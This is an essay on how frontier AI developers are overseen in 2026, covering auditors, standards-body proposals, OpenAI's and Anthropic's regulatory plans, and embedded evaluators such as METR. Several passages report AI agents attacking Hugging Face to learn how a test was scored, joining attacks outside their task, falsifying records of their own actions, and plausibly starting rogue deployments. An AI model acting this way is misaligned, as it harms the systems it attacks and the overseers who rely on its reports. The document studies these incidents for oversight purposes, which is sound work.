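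### What an internal team can catch

Large companies in other industries, particularly banks, have long had staff who check whether controls work. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argues that frontier AI developers should do the same. He uses a model from the Institute of Internal Auditors that divides responsibility for risk into three lines. The people who build and run a product manage its risks day to day. Specialists in risk and compliance advise them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors examine whether these arrangements work and report to the board instead of senior management.

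The July break-in shows why this could matter. Without foreseeing the attack, an internal auditor could have found that OpenAI's monitors were not running by picking a few tests each month and asking for the monitoring records. Reporting this to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee would also have given the committee information it had no staff to collect.

Schuett expects internal auditors to find ineffective practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers. He also says they can fail, because senior managers can capture the team, audits slow other people's work, and auditing depends on people who can recognise a bad practice. Such people are harder to find for a frontier developer than for a bank, because few people know how to contain an AI agent and most of them are already building or testing one.

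The accord only partly protects against capture. The board committee receives the internal team's reports, which gives the team a way around management. But the accord does not specify who hires and dismisses the team's leader, or whether managers may edit a report before directors read it.

The accord also leaves the team's job unclear. The team is to check the controls and make sure that problems are fixed. Following up with the responsible engineers until they fix a fault is ordinary audit work, but if the team makes the repairs itself, it loses the independence that made its opinion useful. The December statement adds to the confusion by describing a team that will "monitor model safety". That is the job of the people an internal auditor is supposed to check, so a company could satisfy the statement by renaming its existing safety team.

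### The company picks its auditor

The external auditor should correct for some of this, but the company chooses the auditor, pays it and agrees on what it will examine. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells such audits. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) warns that two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour. An auditor might assess controls it had helped to design, or it might agree to a narrow scope and find nothing wrong, which customers could take as approval of the whole system.

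Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties, and reports that state what they leave out. Her firm would benefit from rules that favour accredited auditors, especially if those rules shut out small nonprofits with more expertise in AI than in accreditation. But the problem she describes is real, and credit ratings are a worse precedent than any in her article. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them, and this arrangement damaged public trust when the ratings proved wrong.

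The administration's suspicions could narrow the choice of auditors further. Eastland reports that officials distrusted the groups best suited to the work because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called outside assessments "pseudoscience". A company that wants good relations with the White House might prefer a general audit firm. Such a firm would know how to test whether staff follow a procedure, but might not know how to test whether the procedure would contain a model.

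Supporters of a voluntary start reasonably reply that nobody could enforce good audits yet, because too few people know how to do them. By hiring auditors now, six companies could give them a year of experience before Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028. California has also enacted laws creating a process to validate AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

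The experience will help only if auditors learn to do difficult audits. Firms that spend a year producing short, private and favourable reports will instead learn how to please their clients. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could help but may expose them to antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A public body could set the standards with less legal risk, and the signatories would then not be writing the rules for their own inspection.

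### How the brokerage industry regulates itself

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the example AI executives mention most often. It is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses the people who sell securities and settles disputes. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that fees from FINRA's members pay for this work.

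FINRA is a private body, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. Members of the public must outnumber industry representatives on its board. More than 3,000 firms belong to FINRA, and a firm that sells securities to the public generally has to join. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

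On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed something similar for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would provide most of the funding for a standards body, and the federal government would oversee it. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that passed a certain score would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights were public.

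Participation would at first be voluntary. Companies would share a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. It could also test for deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Companies would help write the first tests, but the body would later develop its own and keep them secret so nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

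Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, according to Fortune (2026). Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was involved in developing. The accord that Trump signed in September included the industry funding and outside testing, but no standards body.

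### Five problems with a FINRA for AI

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, two former government AI officials and a digital policy specialist, examined the proposal in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. They accept that a FINRA-like body could work, but identify five problems its designers would have to solve: independence, access and talent, measurement, national security, and legitimacy.

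A standards body for AI would find it harder to stay independent than FINRA does, because it would have a handful of members rather than 3,000. It could lose a large part of its budget if one company left, whereas no single broker can do FINRA much harm by objecting to its fees. Hassabis includes independent experts on the board but does not say that they would be a majority. Even FINRA's rule on public members has not ended the worry that those members will gradually come to share the industry's interests. Nguyen and colleagues would spend company money on shared testing equipment and keep it away from the people who define "safe". A compulsory levy, like the one that pays for New York's new AI office, would also help, because a company could not reduce its payment after a bad result.

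Companies currently decide what evaluators may see, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Hassabis's voluntary phase would leave that largely unchanged. Even in his compulsory phase, testing would begin only shortly before release, too late to cover most internal use. He encourages companies to vet important staff and maintain strong cybersecurity, but as good practice, not as part of the test. Nguyen and colleagues want companies to commit money and access together for several years, including access to internal models, so that they cannot quietly withdraw either.

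The shortage of skilled people makes it harder to keep the evaluating body independent of industry. Hassabis wants substantial industry funding because the body has to compete with AI companies for staff and computing power. He is probably right that a poorly funded evaluator would miss things. Nguyen and colleagues would let companies lend engineers to build testing tools. Their proposal would also train a separate profession of evaluators, with rules that discourage them from using the job as a step towards working for a developer.

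Making a pass compulsory also requires a reliable test. Developers keep reaching the top of existing benchmarks, evaluators rarely report how uncertain their results are, and a company can change a model after it passes. For these reasons, Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single model at a single point in time. This approach suits security especially well, but it would considerably change Hassabis's plan, whose final stage depends on individual models passing or failing.

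FINRA has never had to protect findings that would be valuable to foreign spies. A body with early access to every leading model would hold many such findings, and the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in December show how quickly they could arise. Nguyen and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which results to publish, which to share only with the developer and which to classify. They would let a small group of cleared intelligence staff advise on threats, but would not let the government write the tests.

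Hassabis also hopes that other countries will adopt the American standards. Allies have little reason to trust an industry-funded American body on which they have no seats, and the US government's brief attempt in September to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute will not have reassured them. The public may also distrust the body if it studies hacking and bioweapons but ignores jobs and privacy.

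The law would probably also require a federal agency to confirm a standards body's most important decisions. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body may not exercise that much government power unsupervised. Barring a model from the American market resembles expelling a broker. The agency reviewing such decisions would need enough expertise to evaluate them itself.

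### OpenAI's plan: compulsory tests, no veto

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on June 2, OpenAI had already proposed giving the main role to the government. The plan would expand CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, and give it permanent legal authority, public funding and access to classified computers. Khan (2026) notes that the paper appeared in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, while Altman was meeting congressional leaders.

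Under OpenAI's proposal, once CAISI had the staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI would test their abilities and safeguards and could recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The company would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. A company that ignored a serious warning would have to do so publicly, which could drive away customers or strengthen a later lawsuit. The proposal would also bar federal agencies from using unevaluated frontier systems, so a company that skipped the test would lose government business.

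CAISI would have a deadline set by law. If it missed the deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the company could release the model without penalty. This would give the agency a reason to work quickly and protect companies from a government that never decides. But Congress could turn the compulsory evaluation into a formality by cutting CAISI's budget. Evaluators are also most likely to run out of time on unusual models, which may be the ones that most need testing. A single short extension, with a public explanation, would resolve many of those cases without making companies wait indefinitely.

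OpenAI's plan would let outsiders see more than Hassabis's would. Organisations certified by CAISI would periodically assess how well a company protects its models, what it uses internally and how far it has automated AI development. Companies would also have to report unauthorised access to sensitive weights. That requirement could close the gap that California and New York leave for thefts in which nobody is hurt, although the phrase "deployed models" leaves some doubt about whether it covers weights stolen before launch.

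In exchange, the federal law would override state laws on the same risks, giving companies one set of rules to follow. California could no longer experiment with stricter rules, and the only law left might be a federal one with no veto. OpenAI had obvious reasons to want this arrangement. Within a month, however, the government had decided which customers could use GPT-5.6, and none of the limits in OpenAI's blueprint applied to that decision.

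### Amodei's plan: a power to block

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes giving the government the power to block AI releases. His model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs before airlines can fly them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts his proposal, which would give an agency this power from the first day, with Hassabis's preference for a system that starts out voluntary.

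Anthropic published a detailed proposal in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that qualified outsiders would test models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The rules would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would close the gap SB 53 leaves for well-funded laboratories with no sales.

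Amodei went further on November 30, after the summer's break-ins. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises his proposals. A company would have to assess the risks before it trained a model or used it internally, and the government could block a model that independent testers found unsafe. Outside evaluators would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei also suggested that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor.

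These proposals cover internal deployment, which a rule about public release does not affect. The waiting period would give evaluators time to find problems before a flawed model influenced the next one. But it would be difficult to enforce, because an inspector would have to distinguish an engineer who asks a model to correct code from one who uses it to design a better model. Only someone with continuing access to the company's systems would have much chance of doing so.

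Critics said the plan was too weak. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, argued that slowing development would not be enough. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states would continue. He also presented his principles as a minimum and opposed broad federal limits on state laws, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

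Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had been privately circulating a more cautious draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

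Requiring officials to go to court first would have protected Anthropic from a repeat of the June 12 letter. But "imminent" harm is hard to prove when the harm depends on what a future user does with the model. Officials might know that a model could help to build a weapon without being able to show that anyone was about to build one. A judge would also have to settle a technical dispute between the government's experts and the company's, possibly while the model was on sale.

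### Comparing the plans

The proposals all rely on outside testing, but they give the results to different people.

| Plan | Who tests | Who decides on a release | Time allowed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | An auditor the company hires | The company | No limit | None needed, as nobody can block |
| Hassabis, voluntary phase | Standards body, with federal agencies | The company | Up to 30 days before release | None needed |
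| Hassabis, compulsory phase | Standards body, with federal agencies | The standards body, through a required pass | No separate limit | None described |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | The company | A legal deadline, after which the company may release | None needed, as CAISI cannot block |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Evaluators without a licence | A court, at the government's request | As long as the court takes | The company can contest the block in court |
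| Amodei's November proposals | Independent testers | The government can block | 60 to 90 days before a model helps build its successor | Protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which he requested in June |

Appeals matter most when an outside body can block a model. Companies can normally challenge a federal agency's final decision in court, even if the law that gave the agency its power does not mention appeals, but the case may take months. By then a competitor could have released a better model, and winning would do the company little good. The leaked bill avoids this problem by making the government wait for a judge, but a dangerous model would stay available in the meantime.

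A temporary block would be a better compromise than either. An agency could stop a release immediately, give the company its reasons and have a few days to persuade a judge that the block should continue. The government could still have acted as fast as it did on June 12, but it would have had to explain to a judge why Anthropic's existing safeguards were inadequate. The agency would need to publish criteria for judges to apply, and the judges would need technical advisers.

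OpenAI's blueprint better addresses what outsiders should see. Even an agency with a strong veto can use it badly if it relies on the company's own description of a model. Regular, compulsory assessments of security and internal use would give officials a reason to intervene earlier and show them which companies had earned a quick release.

The accord acknowledges that it may make sense to turn its commitments into law "over time". Congress has been considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes internal risk management and independent evaluation, but any bill not passed by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to try to pass stronger rules and the White House to resist. Trump would have to sign any bill unless two-thirds of each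 house voted to override his veto, so a bill that starts from the promises he has already endorsed probably has a better chance than one that starts from a power to block releases.

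## Evaluators inside the companies: METR at Anthropic and OpenAI's assessors

In October 2026, six employees of METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, began working inside Anthropic with access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR. No law required either company to let the evaluators in. Each company negotiates with its evaluators over what they may see and publish, and none of the published terms lets an evaluator order a change or stop a release.

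External evaluators have mostly worked from outside the companies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that they often get little time and limited access to models and information, which makes their results less rigorous. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. An embedded evaluator's staff work inside the company with continuing access, so they can follow a model through training and internal use.

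### Four companies share their internal models

METR first tried a halfway arrangement, in which it assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16, 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought, the unedited text in which a model reasons before it acts. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was progressing.

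METR assessed whether these agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

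The assessment covered companies instead of individual models, and METR designed it to run periodically, whether or not a company was about to release a model. That makes it better suited than a pre-launch test to assessing internal deployment.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. No company had the right to approve that report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its findings for approval. But METR also described several ways in which the companies could still shape the result:

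- Until it had approved the use of its information, a company could leave the exercise without the public being told.
- Companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details disappeared without notice.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

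METR openly said the reason was that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. The public learned something important about the industry but could not tell which company had the weakest controls. A regulator or customer would need to know that to hold anyone to account.

METR has also reviewed individual companies' own safety reports. In March, METR (2026) read the full version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and judged the company's redactions against four criteria. This partly solves the problem of redacted safety documents, because an outsider has seen the missing passages and can say whether removing them was reasonable. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of a review of another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research. The second version accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to its public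 text.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited METR in after the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, arrived on July 29 for a planned two-day visit. They found gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on August 26. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

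The investigators used more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged by the agents, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, to explain why the attack happened. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test. They looked for a way to cheat, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Securing the answers would therefore not have removed their reason for attacking. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway.

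The investigators also found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records they examined contained small falsifications. In every kind of audit described here, an evaluator who relies on a company's logs therefore has to ask whether the company's models have tampered with them.

OpenAI was still investigating when METR arrived, and its report drew partly on METR's work. It isn't public which of these findings OpenAI had already reached on its own. But METR gave the public an outsider's explanation of why the agents, which OpenAI had lost control of, acted as they did.

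OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from June 26 to July 13 and excluded earlier incidents during training, the later intrusion into its own systems, its internal investigation and its planned fixes. METR therefore could not judge whether OpenAI had responded properly or whether the fixes would work, two of the most important questions in California's lawsuit.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. The Redwood researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", in a post quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). According to The Decoder, METR believes a full inquiry, including into which parts of a model's training caused the behaviour, could take weeks or months.

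METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 of those quotations in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the rest. It stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, and it stood by those conclusions. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, and admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

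A separate exercise at OpenAI had tighter publication terms. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they saw internal code and documents and could talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and did not let them take its devices out of the building. They found several new weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the researchers could not disclose that it had done so.

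OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified this. METR had also found new weaknesses in a similar three-week test at Anthropic, published in March. So evaluators with no power to order changes can still bring them about, at least when a company wants to know about a problem and can fix it easily. A finding that a company should delay a valuable model would be a harder test of evaluators' influence.

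### The argument over who controls publication

After the summer's break-ins, both companies promised outside evaluators more independence. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish important findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish.

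The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Evaluators wanted to control their own findings, and more than 200 researchers had signed a public letter calling for that control, broad access and protection from retaliation.

These aims are hard to reconcile because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a detail of how a company trains its models might help a competitor and also explain why the models deceive their monitors. A company that can remove every trade secret may therefore remove the evidence for a finding but leave the finding.

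By October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed, according to one of Reuters' sources. On October 14 METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, which gave the company no right to veto the findings. Reuters had published its account of the talks earlier that week, but Anthropic's position had apparently begun to change before then. Amodei's public promise probably mattered more than Reuters' account, since a veto would have clearly contradicted it.

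Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that it had not sought significant control in all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Evaluators in the monitoring test at OpenAI that summer had not been allowed to disclose this.

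### What METR can see at Anthropic

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (the design of the network).

Anthropic cannot veto what METR reports about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies keeping some safety information private on the grounds that it might help malicious actors or be commercially sensitive, like details of training and computing power. If METR disagrees with a redaction, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

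METR's right to object gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, because readers would suspect that a passage METR wanted them to see contained something damaging. But they still wouldn't know whether the redaction was justified. An independent arbitrator who could read the passage and publish a decision would settle such disputes better than a public argument.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators:

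1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in this tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
2. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can publicly dispute.
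3. The third tier adds access similar to an employee's, with much the same publication rights as the second. METR is in this tier.

The tiers let Anthropic build trust with a new evaluator before showing it everything, but they also give the evaluator a reason not to upset the company early on. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review. A first-tier evaluator that finds something embarrassing needs Anthropic's permission to publish it, and Anthropic also decides whether the evaluator moves up a tier.

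METR has continued to publish since the arrangement began. It reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, in October and November. It also lists an independent assessment of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October. No public dispute over a redaction has yet tested its new rights.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access", but the agreements OpenAI announced on November 16 are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a separate task.

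| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by being rewarded for success | METR sets its own priorities within that run, and a second assessment, of monitoring, depends on agreeing its scope |
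| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site, with a longer assessment planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Assessors can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, depending on the task. These can include saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Testing a public model gives an evaluator far less access. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it may also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right it considers essential.

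Apollo can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI first. thezvi quotes a further condition in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

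Checking what one employee says before publishing it is reasonable. The rule about unapproved staff is harder to defend, because an engineer who knows that managers ignored a warning is unlikely to tell an assessor who must first inform the company. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all.

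OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Both sides have a point about access, but what the assessments cover may be the bigger problem. thezvi notes that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. In July OpenAI had suitable monitors but was not running them on the tests that led to the break-in. An assessor who examined only how well those monitors worked might have given them a good report. None of the four assessments covers how OpenAI protects model weights from theft either.

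Transluce's planned second assessment should come closer to release decisions, since OpenAI intends to share information on how test results affect them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says it will give independent insights to both the company and the public. In the first assessment, however, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so only OpenAI will get those results.

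### Four levels of assurance

Readers need a way to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. The auditor has to take less on trust at each higher level.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible in January 2026? |
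|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of the information the company supplies | Yes, the best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Some company statements that the auditor cannot check | Yes, as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | A fuller range of systems, processes and risks | Less than at AAL-2, though the company could still hide something important | No |
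| AAL-4 | The full range, with enough evidence to rule out significant deception | Almost nothing that would change the conclusion | No |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI. The two highest levels need new technical methods as well as more access. For example, no number of staff interviews would reliably reveal that a company was running a copy of a model on computers the auditor didn't know about.

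The following placement of METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the author's own, not a rating by METR or by Brundage and colleagues. It is based on the announced terms, and METR's access in practice could be better or worse than those terms suggest.

- **Access to non-public information:** AAL-2. METR can use much of what Anthropic's own risk assessors use, although the architecture stays closed.
- **Reliance on the company's word:** AAL-2. Six people with accounts on internal systems can look for records themselves instead of waiting for the company to choose them. They cannot be sure that the records are complete.
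- **The company as a whole:** AAL-2. METR can report on incidents and practices as well as on models.
- **Range of risks:** AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction. METR's recent reviews at Anthropic concern misaligned behaviour and automated research. It has tested some internal security systems, but has not published an assessment of how well Anthropic protects its weights.
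- **Ability to rule out deception:** below AAL-4, like every existing arrangement.

The arrangement therefore comes close to AAL-2 for the risk that a model escapes control, but is near AAL-1 for the company's security against theft. OpenAI's agreements are mostly at AAL-1 because each covers a narrow question chosen in advance, though some give evaluators deeper access than they usually get.

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change. Embedding evaluators should help most here, because an evaluator who is still at the company when engineers change a safeguard can withdraw an earlier conclusion, while a visiting team may never hear about the change.

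### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, government employees who work full time inside the largest banks. It admits that the comparison is imperfect (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Both learn how an institution works by watching it continuously, and can notice a problem before it appears in any public document.

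At Anthropic, METR has none of the legal rights of a federal bank examiner. American law entitles examiners to inspect all of a national bank's affairs and to question its officers under oath. A bank that dislikes an examiner's conclusions cannot dismiss the examiner or immediately switch to a more agreeable agency. If it ignores a serious finding, regulators can order it to change, fine it or remove its executives. No agency is obliged to act on METR's findings.

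Regulators with the legal authority to act do not always use it. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had identified many of its weaknesses, but the Fed's own review found that they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Examiners who spend years in one bank can also come to see its problems as its managers do, and METR's staff will face the same risk.

METR can publish its findings, which is an advantage over bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential, partly because bad news could start a run on a bank. Publication is METR's main substitute for enforcement, so it has to publish critical reports even when the company would rather end the relationship.

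Expelling METR would embarrass Anthropic after it announced the arrangement so publicly, and METR could presumably tell people that it had left. The February exercise offered less protection, because a company could withdraw silently. Still, embarrassment is a weak deterrent when the alternative is a report that delays a profitable model. A contract could help by requiring several months' notice and letting the evaluator publish a final report if the company ends the work early. A law requiring embedded evaluators, like the one Amodei proposed in November, would remove the company's choice.

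### Six people, chosen by the company

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," though he would still rather have them than not. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He points out that large banks have teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

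An auditor can catch routine failures, such as tests run without monitoring, by reading a random sample. But a sample can easily miss a rare, serious problem, and the August inquiry showed that AI tools cannot yet be trusted to read the rest.

More money is becoming available, but the shortage of skilled people will be harder to solve. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

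Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, which raises the question of independence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

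METR refuses payment, but it is not fully independent because a company can still take away its access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR's own admissions about tone and omitted claims support her view. In METR's defence, it disclosed those compromises and published weaknesses in both companies' monitoring. On balance, its factual findings seem trustworthy, but readers should be more careful about what it chose not to emphasise.

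To make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, disclosure of auditors' financial ties and a waiting period for people moving between auditing and industry. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that supervises American accounting firms. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. This would deal with bad auditors, but a company could still choose the most lenient of the good ones unless someone else appointed the auditor.

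Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information either time. In October, the companies discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. This would limit what one person could leak, but it would also make it harder to find people who could compare Anthropic's precautions with OpenAI's.

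## Pressure without authority: employees, watchdogs, insurers and Meta's Oversight Board

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. Most people who want to influence a frontier developer have neither such an agreement nor legal power. They can publish what they know, complain to an official, or refuse to work for the company, insure it or invest in it. Such pressure sometimes works, as in 2024, when it made OpenAI drop an agreement that had kept former employees quiet. There is far less evidence that it has changed how any company guards its model weights or when it releases a model.

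### OpenAI's former employees, 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The news site Vox published the terms after a researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, left without signing. Sam Altman apologised within days, and OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not enforce the promise.

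The pressure worked because former employees had the documents and a journalist could check them. OpenAI also cared a great deal about the opinion of its current staff and possible recruits, who had a personal interest in the result. And OpenAI lost very little by giving in.

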